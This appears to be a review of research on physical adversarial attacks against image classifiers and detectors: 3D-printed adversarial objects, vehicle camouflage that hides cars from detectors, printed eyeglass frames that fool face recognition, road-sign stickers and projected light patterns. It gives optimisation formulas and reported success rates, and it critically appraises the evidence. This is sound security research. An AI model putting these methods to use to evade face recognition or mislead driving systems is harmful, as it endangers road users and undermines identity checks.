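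Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, keep the same sampling but change how the gradients are averaged. In a plain average, similar views contribute nearly the same gradient several times, while gradients from very different views can cancel. Their method sorts the gradients by loss, with the hardest view first, removes from each one any component that lies along the gradients before it, and then averages the results.

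In the two-pixel example, if the unswapped view has the higher loss, its gradient stays (3, −2) and the other becomes about (0.77, 1.15). Their average, (1.88, −0.42), helps the attack on the first view and hurts it on the second. On the next step the order reverses. The two steps add up to (1.46, 1.46), against (1, 1) for two steps of plain averaging, so the attacker reaches the same perturbation in fewer steps. Liang and colleagues report average gains in attack success rate of 13.46% across distances and 11.03% across angles over earlier methods, though their full method also spreads gradients to neighbouring points of the texture.

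Finally, an attacker can make the sampling less random. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) used EOT, now a standard test for such defences, against a classifier that applied a random series of transformations to every input. The classifier was 70.8% accurate under attack when the attacker drew a new order of transformations for every sample, but only 51.4% accurate when the attacker used the same order for all the samples within a step. Using a single order makes the gradient in each step slightly wrong, but also less noisy. The lower noise may not fully explain the 19-point drop in accuracy, because the measured variance fell only from 0.97 to 0.94.

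## Adversarial textures for three-dimensional objects

When an object rotates, one side turns out of sight, another comes into view, and the parts near the outline look narrower. Image transformations can't reproduce this, since no amount of rotating, stretching or brightening a photograph of a turtle's back will show its belly. An attacker who wants to mislead a classifier from every side therefore has to optimise the object's surface, and needs a way to calculate how that surface would appear in an image taken from each direction.

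Athalye and colleagues solved this by treating 3D rendering, which computes a picture from a 3D model, as one more transformation inside EOT.

### Rendering as a matrix

A 3D model usually consists of a mesh, which is a network of small triangles that gives the shape, and a texture, which is a flat image that wraps around the mesh. The attacker changes only the texture $x$. The transformation $t$ now takes a texture and returns a picture of the whole object in some pose. If the pose and lighting are fixed, simple rendering has the same form as the flat-image transformations:

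$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

- $x$ is the texture, as a list of colour values.
- $M$ is a matrix with one row for each colour value in the picture and one column for each colour value in the texture.
- $b$ holds everything that doesn't depend on the texture, mainly the background.

Each row of $M$ contains the weights for one value in the picture. Suppose the line of sight through a pixel meets the surface at a point between four texture pixels, a quarter of the way across and halfway down. Bilinear interpolation, a common way of blending them, gives the two nearer texture pixels a weight of 0.375 each and the two farther ones 0.125 each. If that part of a matte surface receives half as much light, all four weights halve. A pixel that shows only background has a row of zeros, and $b$ supplies its colour. A texture pixel on the far side of the object has a column of zeros, because it can't affect the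 picture.

As with flat images, multiplying by the transpose of the matrix converts the gradient for the picture into the gradient for the texture. If the gradient at the pixel above is 2, each of the two nearer texture pixels receives 0.75 and each of the farther ones 0.25. Standard renderers compute which texture coordinates appear at each point on the screen. Athalye and colleagues modified one to output those coordinates, then differentiated $Mx + b$ rather than the renderer itself.

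The rendered image is linear in the texture but not in the pose. If the turtle turns by a few degrees, every line of sight meets the shell at a different point, so the weights in $M$ move to different columns. The renderer must compute a new $M$ and $b$ for each pose. The attacker doesn't need a gradient with respect to the pose, since EOT draws poses at random.

The researchers averaged the loss over batches of 40 poses. Because new poses took a lot of computation, they reused up to 80% of each batch in the next step, so a step needed as few as 8 new poses. With 8 new poses per step, the renderer does a fifth of the work, and each pose is used for five steps on average. However, reusing poses means the sampling errors in successive steps are no longer independent, so they cancel more slowly.

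### Two hundred textures in simulation

The first test used ten models from 3D asset sites: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. For each one, Athalye and colleagues picked 20 target classes at random and optimised a texture for each target, again with white-box access to Inception v3. The object could have any orientation against a plain background of any colour from dark grey to white. They then tested each of the 200 textures in 100 new random poses.

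Adversariality averaged 83.4%, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Most textures worked in nearly every pose, but a minority did much worse. Inception v3 gave the correct label in 1.1% of the adversarial views and 68.8% of the views with the original textures. It misclassified nearly a third of the unaltered views, probably because people rarely photograph cars and sofas from below.

The distribution covered all possible rotations but only a narrow range of distances. The farthest camera position was 1.2 times as far away as the nearest, so the experiment didn't test whether the textures survive larger changes in distance.

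### A turtle and a baseball

For the physical test, the researchers had a turtle and a baseball made with commercial full-colour 3D printing. The printed colours were noticeably wrong, and the error varied between prints, so a single measured correction would not have been enough. The researchers added the likely colour errors to the transformation distribution, along with simple models of lighting and camera noise. They drew each quantity below at random within its range, on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

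| Effect | Range |
|---|---|
| Brightness, added to all colours | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Brightness, multiplying all colours | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Each colour channel separately, added | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Each colour channel separately, multiplied | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | 0 to 0.1 |

These ranges are so wide that the multiplying factors alone can turn a red value of 0.4 into anything from 0.14 to the maximum. The simulated lighting is also crude, because each random draw changes the light evenly across the picture, with no shadows or highlights. Athalye and colleagues think a better printer or a more detailed model of its colours would have let them use a smaller perturbation.

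The researchers again chose the targets at random, "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. They took 100 photographs of each object from different viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of them, gave it another wrong label in 16% and recognised it as a turtle in 2%. For the baseball, the figures were 59% espresso, 31% another wrong label and 10% correct. The classifier had correctly labelled every photograph of both objects printed with their normal textures, so printing and photographing alone didn't cause the errors.

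This was the first demonstration of a solid object that is adversarial from most sides, and it answered much of Lu and colleagues' question about whether such objects could exist. The percentages deserve less weight, because they come from two objects and one classifier from 2015, whose parameters the attackers had. The photographer chose the viewpoints by walking round each object and moving the camera up and down, so the figures aren't estimates for any defined set of views. Even with randomly drawn viewpoints, 100 photographs would leave a margin of error of eight to ten percentage points. With only two objects, it's also impossible to tell whether the baseball did worse because of its shape, its target or its print.

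### Changing the shape

The formula *Mx + b* works because the attacker does not change the object's shape. If the shape can change, the outline can move, and the gradient is no longer useful at the edges. A pixel near the outline shows the background until the edge of a triangle passes the pixel's centre, and then it jumps to the colour of the object. The rate of change is zero on both sides of the jump, so the attacker cannot use it to decide which way to move the edge.

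Differentiable rendering gets round this problem, and computes how each rendered pixel changes when an object's texture or shape changes. *Advances in Neural 3D Mesh Texturing* (2026), a survey, describes two approaches for renderers that draw triangles. Some substitute an approximate gradient, and others reformulate the drawing step so that it has a usable one. A typical reformulation blurs the edge:

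$$c(e) = c_0 + (c_1 - c_0)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{e - p}{s}\right)$$

- $c(e)$ is the colour of the pixel when the edge is at position $e$.
- $p$ is the position of the pixel's centre.
- $c_0$ and $c_1$ are the colours of the background and the object.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1.
- $s$ sets the width of the blur.

The colour now changes gradually as the edge approaches, which provides a gradient to follow but makes the picture slightly wrong. Ray-tracing renderers instead estimate the gradient by random sampling, with special treatment for the edges.

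Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, used an approximate renderer of this kind to build adversarial meshes. They started with models that have a single uniform colour, so that a classifier can recognise them only by shape, and moved the vertices where the triangles meet. Moving a vertex tilts the triangles around it, which changes how they catch the light. To keep the surface smooth, they penalised differences between the movements of neighbouring vertices:

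$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{i} \sum_{q \in N(i)} \lVert \Delta v_i - \Delta v_q \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\Delta v_i$ is how far vertex $i$ has moved, and $N(i)$ is the set of its neighbours. The penalty is zero if all the vertices move together and large if the surface becomes jagged.

With one fixed camera and light, the attack produced the chosen wrong label in at least 98.6% of cases against both Inception v3 and DenseNet, another ImageNet classifier. The attack moved the surface most at sharply curved places near the camera, where a small shift changes the shading most. Forty-nine people saw each image for two seconds and then chose between the true label and the attacker's. They chose the true label 99.3% of the time.

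Fooling the classifier from several directions was much harder. Xiao and colleagues optimised shapes for a fixed set of views and tested them on 20 new views in the same range. The table shows how often the classifier gave the target label.

| Views used to optimise | 15° range | 35° range | 60° range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

More views helped in every column, but even 15 views over 60 degrees gave less than 50% success. The textures for the turtle and the other simulated models worked over all rotations, so shape seems harder to exploit than texture. The comparison isn't direct, since the texture changes were more visible and EOT kept sampling new poses.

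Xiao and colleagues also rendered the meshes in Mitsuba, a slower and more realistic renderer, with the same camera and lights. About 60% still caused some error, but the targeted attack almost entirely failed. Much of the attack therefore depended on details of the simplified renderer. They got better results in individual scenes by estimating the camera and lighting and adding random variation to both, which applies EOT to the estimation errors. They didn't make any physical objects.

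An attacker could also change the lighting. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) computed gradients through a simple physical model of lighting that assumed matte surfaces, distant light sources and no light bouncing between objects. Changing only the lighting made a classifier label a T-shirt as a miniskirt. Xiao and colleagues objected that such lighting changes are visible and hard to arrange outdoors.

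Physical attacks have used adversarial shapes more against lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and doesn't record colour. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) mentions earlier researchers who 3D-printed obstacles optimised to interfere with lidar. Manufacturing is still a limitation. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes car-sized structures that a lidar detects from some directions but not others. The researchers built full-size prototypes of only the simple starting shapes, and printed the optimised versions at 1:35 scale because full-size ones would have needed industrial equipment.

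### Camouflage for whole vehicles

Much of the later work on textures tries to make object detectors miss vehicles, which is called a hiding attack. The first such camouflage, CAMOU (2018), came from researchers who had a realistic simulator but couldn't differentiate it. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) recounts that they trained a neural network to predict the detector's score for a car with a given pattern, searched for the pattern with the lowest predicted score, and alternated between the two steps. The network predicted scores without rendering the car, so the search could settle on a pattern whose predicted score was wrongly low.

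Later researchers switched to differentiable renderers, which gave exact gradients but produced unrealistic images. Some then trained a network to make the images more realistic. *TACO* (2024), which generates camouflage for trucks, uses a network that takes the raw rendering, an image of the same truck in plain grey and a depth map, and outputs the improved image. The network is differentiable, so gradients still reach the texture.

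Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders*, found a simpler solution. Only the painted parts of the car need a gradient, so they drew those with a differentiable renderer and took everything else from CARLA, a driving simulator with more realistic graphics:

$$I = P \cdot I_d + (1 - P) \cdot I_p$$

The mask $P$ is 1 on the painted parts and 0 elsewhere, $I_d$ is the differentiable rendering, and $I_p$ is the image from CARLA. The street, windows and unpainted bodywork are more realistic, but the camouflage still has simplified lighting.

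The turtle's makers printed the whole object, but camouflage for an existing car has to be printed flat and stuck on. Several earlier methods coloured each triangle of the mesh separately, which leaves no flat pattern to print and gives a large triangle on a door no more detail than a tiny one on a mirror. Liu and colleagues instead unfolded the car's surface into a flat map and adjusted it by hand until it stretched the pattern as little as possible.

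They tested the camouflage on a 1:20 model car on a turntable, against Faster R-CNN, the detector they had optimised it for. The detector found both the plain car and a car with a random pattern in 81.8% of video frames, and the camouflaged car in 9.1%. It found the camouflaged car in 50.0% of frames when the method left out the images from CARLA, and in 45.5% when it left out the adjusted map. With four of the earlier camouflages they reproduced (DAS, FCA, UPC and CAC), it found the car in between 61% and 77% of frames.

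That comparison puts the earlier methods at a disadvantage. FCA, for example, is meant to cover the whole car, but here it covered only the same panels as the others, and it had been optimised for a different detector. Every published percentage is a multiple of 1/88, which suggests that the researchers scored only about 88 frames per pattern. Against YOLOv3, removing either of the two improvements raised the detection rate from 1.1% to nearly 80%, higher than the 62.5% for the plain car. A difference that large makes it likely that results vary a lot between prints.

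### Modelling light and material

The turtle's makers treated light as a brightness setting. A physically based renderer computes the light that leaves each point of the surface towards the camera:

$$L_o(\omega_o) = \int_{\Omega} f_r(\omega_i, \omega_o)\, L_i(\omega_i)\, (\omega_i \cdot n)\, d\omega_i$$

- $L_o(\omega_o)$ is the light that leaves in direction $\omega_o$, towards the camera.
- $L_i(\omega_i)$ is the light that arrives from direction $\omega_i$.
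- $n$ is the direction the surface faces, so $\omega_i \cdot n$ is largest for light that arrives head-on.
- $f_r$ describes the material, as the fraction of light from $\omega_i$ that it reflects towards $\omega_o$.
- $\Omega$ is the set of all directions above the surface.

For a perfectly matte surface, $f_r$ is a constant proportional to the surface's own colour, called its albedo. The integral then multiplies the albedo by a brightness, which gives *Mx + b* again. On a glossy surface, however, highlights move as the camera moves and can hide the pattern beneath them.

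Lou and colleagues built a renderer of this kind from photographs using Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a large collection of soft coloured blobs fitted to pictures of it. In the standard version, each blob can have a different colour from each direction, which helps record reflections. An optimiser can then give the same part of a door one pattern from the left and another from the right, which no paint can do. Lou and colleagues therefore store albedo (base colour), roughness and metallic sheen separately from the lighting, and let the attack change only the albedo. Removing this separation weakened the attack, raising the detector's average precision in their simulated test from 0.068 to 0.126.

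*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) describes a method that edits photographs of cars directly, without any such model. Its designers concede that it can't control the albedo, which someone painting a real car would need to know.

For a physical test, Lou and colleagues put stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and took about 1,200 photographs per camouflage, from all around the car at distances of 20 to 50 centimetres. They ran the photographs through YOLOv3, the 2018 detector they had attacked in simulation. They ran the same test on several earlier camouflages, including ACTIVE (2023), RAUCA-E2E (2025), which simulates varied lighting and weather, and GRAC (2025), which models how light interacts with the surface. The table gives the detector's average precision, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

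| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.909 | 0.913 | 0.917 | 0.913 |
| GRAC | 0.614 | 0.450 | 0.816 | 0.627 |
| Liang and colleagues | 0.635 | 0.235 | 0.815 | 0.562 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.361 | 0.221 | 0.453 | 0.345 |
| ACTIVE | 0.347 | 0.243 | 0.396 | 0.328 |
| Lou and colleagues | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.364 | 0.284 |

Lighting clearly matters. Liang and colleagues' camouflage was nearly as good as the best ones in normal light but hid the car only slightly in low light. It's less clear that modelling the light solves the problem, because GRAC also models it and did badly, while the older ACTIVE still did well. Lou and colleagues report a lead of 0.061 over RAUCA-E2E, but ACTIVE has a better average than RAUCA-E2E in their own table, and their lead over ACTIVE is only 0.044.

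The ranking also changed between simulation and the model car. Liang and colleagues' camouflage beat ACTIVE by 0.121 to 0.193 against YOLOv3 in simulation, but lost to it by a wide margin on the model car. A better score in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a camouflage will work better as a sticker.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, report a smaller loss of effectiveness between simulation and a physical object. Their renderer models direct light, light reflected from the surroundings and the reflectance of the material, and it softens edges much as shown above. They printed the camouflage on matte film and put it on a 1:18 model car. It reduced the detectors' confidence below 50% in 66 to 73% of cases, depending on the group of detectors, which is about ten percentage points lower than in simulation. They attribute most of the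 difference to CARLA's scenes, which didn't match the places they photographed. Several older attacks also improved when moved to the new renderer, which supports the idea that their original renderers had limited their effectiveness.

The same group fixed a problem caused by those columns of zeros in $M$. Like many attackers, they add a penalty that smooths the texture so that the pattern survives a camera's blur. The detector's gradient reaches only the visible side of the car, but the penalty acts on the whole texture, so each step smooths away some of the pattern on the hidden side. To prevent this, they keep the hidden part of the texture fixed during each step. Without this change, the success rate in simulation was 9 to 10 points lower.

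Another way to avoid a mismatch between scenes is to optimise inside the simulator. *UNDREAM* (2025) introduces software that converts objects and textures from Unreal Engine, a game engine with realistic graphics, into a differentiable form. According to the paper, patches made outside a simulation often fail when placed in it because they look different there.

These methods remain difficult to compare because each attack has its own renderer, texture format and loss. *ALLUDE* (2026) argues that rebuilding an old attack in a new framework changes the attack, so it applies the published textures unmodified to one common car, with a plain and a random texture as controls. This tests the patterns fairly, though a pattern made for one car may work less well on another.

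All three physical tests used model cars. At 1:24 scale, viewing distances of 20 to 50 centimetres correspond to about 5 to 12 metres from a real car, so the viewing geometry is realistic at close range. The tests did not include dirt, rain or large panels of glossy paint. The renderers assume a rigid object, which suits a car. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) reports that its renderer can't simulate deformation, and that results on soft objects could differ considerably from the simulation.

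## Perturbations that can be printed, attached or projected

With the turtle and the car camouflages, the attacker could alter most of the object's surface. Someone who wants to alter a road sign they don't own, or their own appearance at a checkpoint, can change much less, perhaps with only a few stickers or a pair of glasses. Researchers studying these smaller attacks have had to account for the printer, the surface or the lens during optimisation, because a small perturbation fails if much of it is lost.

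### Eyeglass frames

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) used printed eyeglass frames to fool neural networks that identify people from photographs of their faces. They had white-box access to the networks. The wearer tried to pass either as anyone else (dodging, or untargeted attack) or as one chosen person (impersonation, or targeted attack).

In digital photographs, changing the whole face by an average of only 1.7 levels per pixel fooled the face-recognition networks every time. But printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, which would obscure such a small change. Eyeglass frames cover only about 6.5% of the image, but the attacker can colour them freely, and glasses do not look out of place on a face.

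To choose the colours for an impersonation, they minimised

$$\sum_{x \in X} \ell(x + r, c_t) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

- $r$ is the perturbation, confined to the frames.
- $X$ is a set of photographs of the wearer.
- $\ell$ is the loss for the target person $c_t$.
- $TV$ is the total variation, a penalty on abrupt changes of colour.
- $NPS$ is the non-printability score, a penalty on colours that a printer cannot reproduce.
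- $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ set the weights of the penalties.

Optimizing one pattern over several photographs makes it work across small changes of pose and expression. Glasses also slip, so each optimization step shifted the frames by up to three pixels and rotated them by up to four degrees. This is much the same idea as EOT, which was named a year later.

The total variation adds up the differences between each pixel and two of its neighbours:

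$$TV(r) = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(r_{i,j} - r_{i+1,j})^2 + (r_{i,j} - r_{i,j+1})^2}$$

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a checkerboard of single black and white pixels adds about 1.41 per pixel to the total variation, while a ramp that rises by 0.01 from one column to the next adds 0.01. Minimising total variation therefore favours broad patches of similar colour, which cameras record more accurately and which look more like ordinary glasses.

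The non-printability score of a pixel with colour $\hat p$ is the product of its distances to every colour in a printable set $P$:

$$NPS(\hat p) = \prod_{p \in P} \lvert \hat p - p \rvert$$

A perturbation's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, and each pixel's score is the product of its distances from the printable colours. If a printer can produce only two greys, 0.2 and 0.6, a pixel of 0.6 scores 0.4 × 0 = 0 and a white pixel (1.0) scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The product is zero when a pixel matches any one printable colour, whereas a sum of distances would pull every pixel towards the middle of the palette.

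To find $P$, Sharif and colleagues printed a colour chart, photographed it and reduced more than 10,000 measured colours to 30. Because the score is a product over all 30 colours, a pixel at a distance of 0.5 from each would score only about one billionth. Unless the software rescaled the colours, the penalty may therefore have had very little effect. They report no results with either penalty removed, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. They also corrected the colours after the optimisation, by measuring how the printer altered each one and requesting the colour that would print closest to the one they wanted.

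They printed the frames on glossy photo paper for about 22 cents a pair and fixed them to real glasses. Three of the researchers wore them in tests of two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. The last column includes only impersonations in which the network's confidence passed a threshold that an operator might set to reject doubtful matches (0.85 for the smaller network and 0.90 for the larger).

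| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Wearer C never dodged the smaller network with the normal frames, but he fooled it with larger ones that covered 10% of the image. He was the only one of the three who wore glasses in the training photographs, and Sharif and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate glasses with him.

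The networks recognised all the wearers in the control photographs, but those photographs showed them without any glasses, so they don't establish how often plain printed frames would have caused an error. This matters for dodging because randomly coloured frames fooled a commercial face-recognition service on several images in a separate digital test. Random frames are much less likely to produce one chosen identity out of 143, so the two perfect impersonations on the larger network are the best evidence that the optimised pattern caused the errors.

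The conditions were also easy, because the wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows and kept a neutral expression. This setup is more like a camera at an office door than one in a street. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), the same group generated frames with a neural network instead of optimising each pair directly.

### Robust Physical Perturbations

A car approaching a road sign photographs it from constantly changing distances and angles, in whatever light there is. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, chose road signs for this reason. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, minimises

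$$\lambda \lVert M_x \cdot \delta \rVert_p + NPS + \mathbb{E}_{x_i \sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

- $\delta$ is the perturbation.
- $M_x$ is the mask, which is 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 elsewhere.
- $\lambda$ sets the penalty on the size of the perturbation.
- $X^V$ is a distribution of images of the sign under varying conditions, and $x_i$ is one draw from it.
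- $T_i$ is the alignment function, which moves the perturbation to fit the sign in image $x_i$.
- $f_\theta$ is the classifier, and $J$ is its loss for the target class $y^*$.

The mask sets the perturbation's shape and keeps it on the sign, since an attacker can't control the background. Eykholt and colleagues found that the mask's position affected the success rate, so they first optimised over the whole sign with a penalty that favours changing few pixels. They then placed the mask where the changes had concentrated and optimised again. Some masks resembled graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and tend to ignore.

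The second term is the non-printability score used for the eyeglass frames. It matters less for stickers that end up black and white, because nearly any printer can produce those colours.

The third term averages the loss over real photographs of the sign, taken at different distances and angles and in different light, and synthetic versions with random crops, brightness changes and geometric changes. The alignment function is needed because the sign is in a different place in each image. If the sign appears rotated by ten degrees, $T_i$ rotates the stickers by ten degrees too.

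Eykholt and colleagues trained both of the classifiers they attacked. LISA-CNN, a small network with three convolutional layers, distinguishes 17 kinds of US road sign with 91% accuracy. GTSRB-CNN distinguishes German road signs, with US stop signs replacing the German ones, with 95.7% accuracy.

In the lab test, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of angle and distance, with distances from 1.5 to 12 metres. In the road test, they filmed from a car that started about 76 metres away and drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. A trial counted as a success only if the classifier labelled the altered sign as the chosen speed limit and labelled the clean sign correctly under matching conditions.

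| Perturbation on a stop sign | Classifier | Lab | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | not reported |
| Black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Similar stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

These rates are high enough to defeat the majority vote over frames that Lu and colleagues proposed a few months earlier. However, each lab percentage comes from only 15 photographs, and some of the successes were narrow. At 1.5 metres and 45 degrees, LISA-CNN gave the sign with black and white stickers a probability of 0.37 for "speed limit 45" and 0.31 for "stop". The graffiti stickers failed in four of the five photographs taken at 1.5 metres but in only one of the ten taken from farther away, another case where moving closer weakened an attack.

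The researchers also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it as in the images used for the optimisation. When they used loose random crops instead, the black and white stickers produced the target label in 70% of cases on LISA-CNN, and the similar set did so in 60% on GTSRB-CNN. Most of the remaining crops still got another wrong label. A car would need a detector to find the sign first, and other researchers soon objected that standard detectors resisted these stickers.

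The method also worked on other objects and a larger classifier. A sticker on a microwave made Inception v3 output "phone" in nine of ten photographs, and one on a coffee mug produced "cash machine" in ten of fourteen.

### Photographs or simulated changes

Eykholt and colleagues argue that purely synthetic transformations, such as Athalye's, can miss subtle physical effects. Their photographs of the unaltered sign contain real shadows, lens blur and sensor noise. But software adds the stickers afterwards, so how they would print and reflect light is still simulated or left out.

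They did not rerun the attack with synthetic changes alone, so their experiment can't show how much the photographs helped. Athalye and colleagues used no real images when optimising their turtle, which still fooled its classifier, but they varied colour and brightness over very wide ranges. Photographs could let an attacker use narrower ranges and so a fainter perturbation.

Researchers can also measure one part of the physical process and simulate the rest. In September 2026, Shrestha and colleagues did this for ink by restricting the optimiser to colours that their printer had produced on a scanned chart. For comparison, they made patches with a palette spaced evenly over all digital colours, keeping the other 17 recorded settings the same. They optimised three patches per palette and placed them on vehicle roofs in simulated aerial images.

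The real palette strengthened the attack against DeepLabv3, a model that labels every pixel of an image, even though the printed colours were much duller. The average attack success rate rose from 65.5% to 77.5%. An ordinary decal of the same size caused failures in 17.3% of cases. The real palette also helped against two smaller models of the same type. But it reduced success against CLIPSeg, which segments whatever a text prompt describes, from 55.3% to 43.4%, and it slightly weakened the attack on two of four object detectors. These tests were digital, so the patches with the idealised palette kept colours that the printer would have changed, and the comparison doesn't show how much printing would weaken them.

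Shrestha and colleagues first suspected that weaker colours lead the optimiser to produce coarse patterns, which survive better at a distance. They tested this with eleven more palettes against one model. More saturated palettes did about as well as the measured one (14.2% and 14.6%, compared with 15.1%), and the number of colours had no consistent effect. But three palettes with the same number of colours and similar lightness and saturation, differing mainly in hue, scored 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. The choice of hues seems to matter more than the number of colours or their saturation, although each of these palettes had only one optimisation run. If that is right, a penalty based on a generic list of printable colours could easily steer an attacker to the wrong hues.

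Restricting the colours didn't make the attack work on real objects. Shrestha and colleagues printed the decal, put it on two die-cast vehicles and photographed each vehicle with and without it. In all 21 pairs that matched the simulated range of altitudes, a detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal. They calculate that the true success rate is at most 13.3%, with 95% confidence, which doesn't exclude the 12.1% they saw in simulation. They treat the 21 pairs as independent, but the pairs came from only seven camera poses. If each pose counts as one trial, the upper limit rises to about 35%.

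### Patches around the edge of a sign

Stickers across the middle of a sign are easy to notice because drivers look there for the number or arrow. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (December 2025) restricted the perturbation to a thin ring around the sign's border. The ring's width is 4% of the image's shorter side, and it covers less than a tenth of the pixels on average. A neural network generates the colours, with penalties that keep them close to the sign's own colours and texture. The method also averages over four random transformations per step, with rotations of up to 15 degrees and small changes in size, brightness and contrast.

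In digital tests on 265 road-sign images, the best success rates against four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%. A wider ring raised the success rate but covered more of the sign. For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed whole altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away, both straight on and from 15 degrees to either side. All four classifiers classified the clean prints correctly. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of cases against the classifier they had optimised it for, and in 43 to 52% against the other three.

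Success changed little with angle but fell with distance, as one would expect, since a thin ring soon becomes narrower than a few pixels. The test did not involve fitting a printed ring onto an existing sign, which is the hardest practical step. The researchers describe the patches as hard to notice, but they measured this with image-similarity scores and did not ask any drivers. By one of these scores, an ordinary square patch disturbed the structure of the image less than the ring did (0.959 against 0.929, where 1 means identical).

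### Light instead of ink

An attacker can also change the light that falls on an object without touching the object. Ji and colleagues list earlier attacks on road signs that used projectors, lasers, neon light, reflected sunlight and shadows. These attacks work from a distance and leave no trace once the light is removed, but the equipment can be expensive and the attacks need suitable ambient light.

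The reasons are easiest to see in a formula for what the camera records. This one is from Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, a projector attack published in November 2026:

$$I = \operatorname{clamp}\Big(\big(f_r\, L_{\text{in}}\, (\omega_p \cdot n) + L_{\text{amb}}\big)^{1/\gamma_c},\, 0,\, 1\Big)$$

- $I$ is the recorded brightness of a point, computed separately for each colour.
- $L_{\text{in}}$ is the light arriving from the projector.
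- $f_r$ is the surface's reflectance and $\omega_p \cdot n$ accounts for the angle of the projector's light, as in the rendering formula for camouflage.
- $L_{\text{amb}}$ is the rest of the light that reaches the camera from that point, mostly from the surroundings.
- $\gamma_c$ describes how the camera converts light into pixel values.
- $\operatorname{clamp}$ cuts off values below 0 or above 1.

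The attacker controls only $L_{\text{in}}$, and the surface multiplies it by $f_r$. A surface that reflects 5% of the light returns a tenth as much of the pattern as one that reflects 50%. This applies to each colour separately, so green light has little effect on a deep red sign. A projector also can't make an object darker than it normally looks, unless it was already lighting the object and the attacker dims parts of that light.

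Ambient light limits the contrast a projector can create. If the projector's contribution is as strong as $L_{\text{amb}}$, it can double the light from a point. If $L_{\text{amb}}$ is a hundred times stronger, as it might be outdoors, the projector adds at most 1%, which changes a pixel value by about one level out of 255. A laser concentrates its power in a narrow beam, so it can remain visible in brighter surroundings, but the attacker can adjust little beyond the beam's colour, width and position.

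Shadow attacks need strong light to block, and they can only darken. Shadows also offer very little detail, so they must change a lot of the image to have an effect. When Ji and colleagues ran a shadow attack digitally for comparison, it fooled a classifier about as often as their edge patches but changed pixels by an average of 19.1 levels, compared with 6.3 for the patches.

### A projection that works from several sides

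Viewpoint affects projections as well as printed patterns. Two earlier methods, SPAA (2022) and CAPAA (2025), used a neural network to predict how a projection would look to a camera in one fixed position, so the optimisation did not account for other positions.

Han and colleagues built a 3D model of each scene with Gaussian splatting. They photographed each scene from 18 positions under several projected patterns, which let them estimate the surface's colour and roughness separately from the lighting. They then optimised one faint projection for all 18 views and three ImageNet classifiers at once. Finally, they projected it onto the real object and photographed the result from 20 new positions. For one object, an envelope, the new positions were 63 to 75 centimetres away and up to 57 degrees to the side.

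Across five scenes, the projection caused an error in 74.9% of trials, compared with 58.3% for SPAA and 56.9% for CAPAA. It produced a chosen wrong label in 32.0% of trials, compared with 7.2% for SPAA and 18.8% for CAPAA. The colour change averaged about 1.6 on the CIEDE2000 scale, slightly above the smallest difference people can notice.

The targeted figures are more reliable than the untargeted ones. The untargeted test counted any label as an error if it differed from the classifier's most frequent label under plain grey light, so a view that the classifier would have misread anyway counted as a success. The optimisation used all three classifiers, so the results don't show whether the projection would fool a new one.

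To find out whether the number of views mattered, Han and colleagues repeated the attack on three other scenes:

| Views used to optimise | Any error | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

Each increase in the number of views helped, as it did for adversarial shapes. The results in the last row are much higher than those for the first five scenes, which also used 18 views, so success must depend heavily on the object. The method worked poorly on a dark basketball, which absorbed most of the projected light, and on a leafy plant, whose leaves hid one another. It never made the classifiers label a teddy bear "sunscreen".

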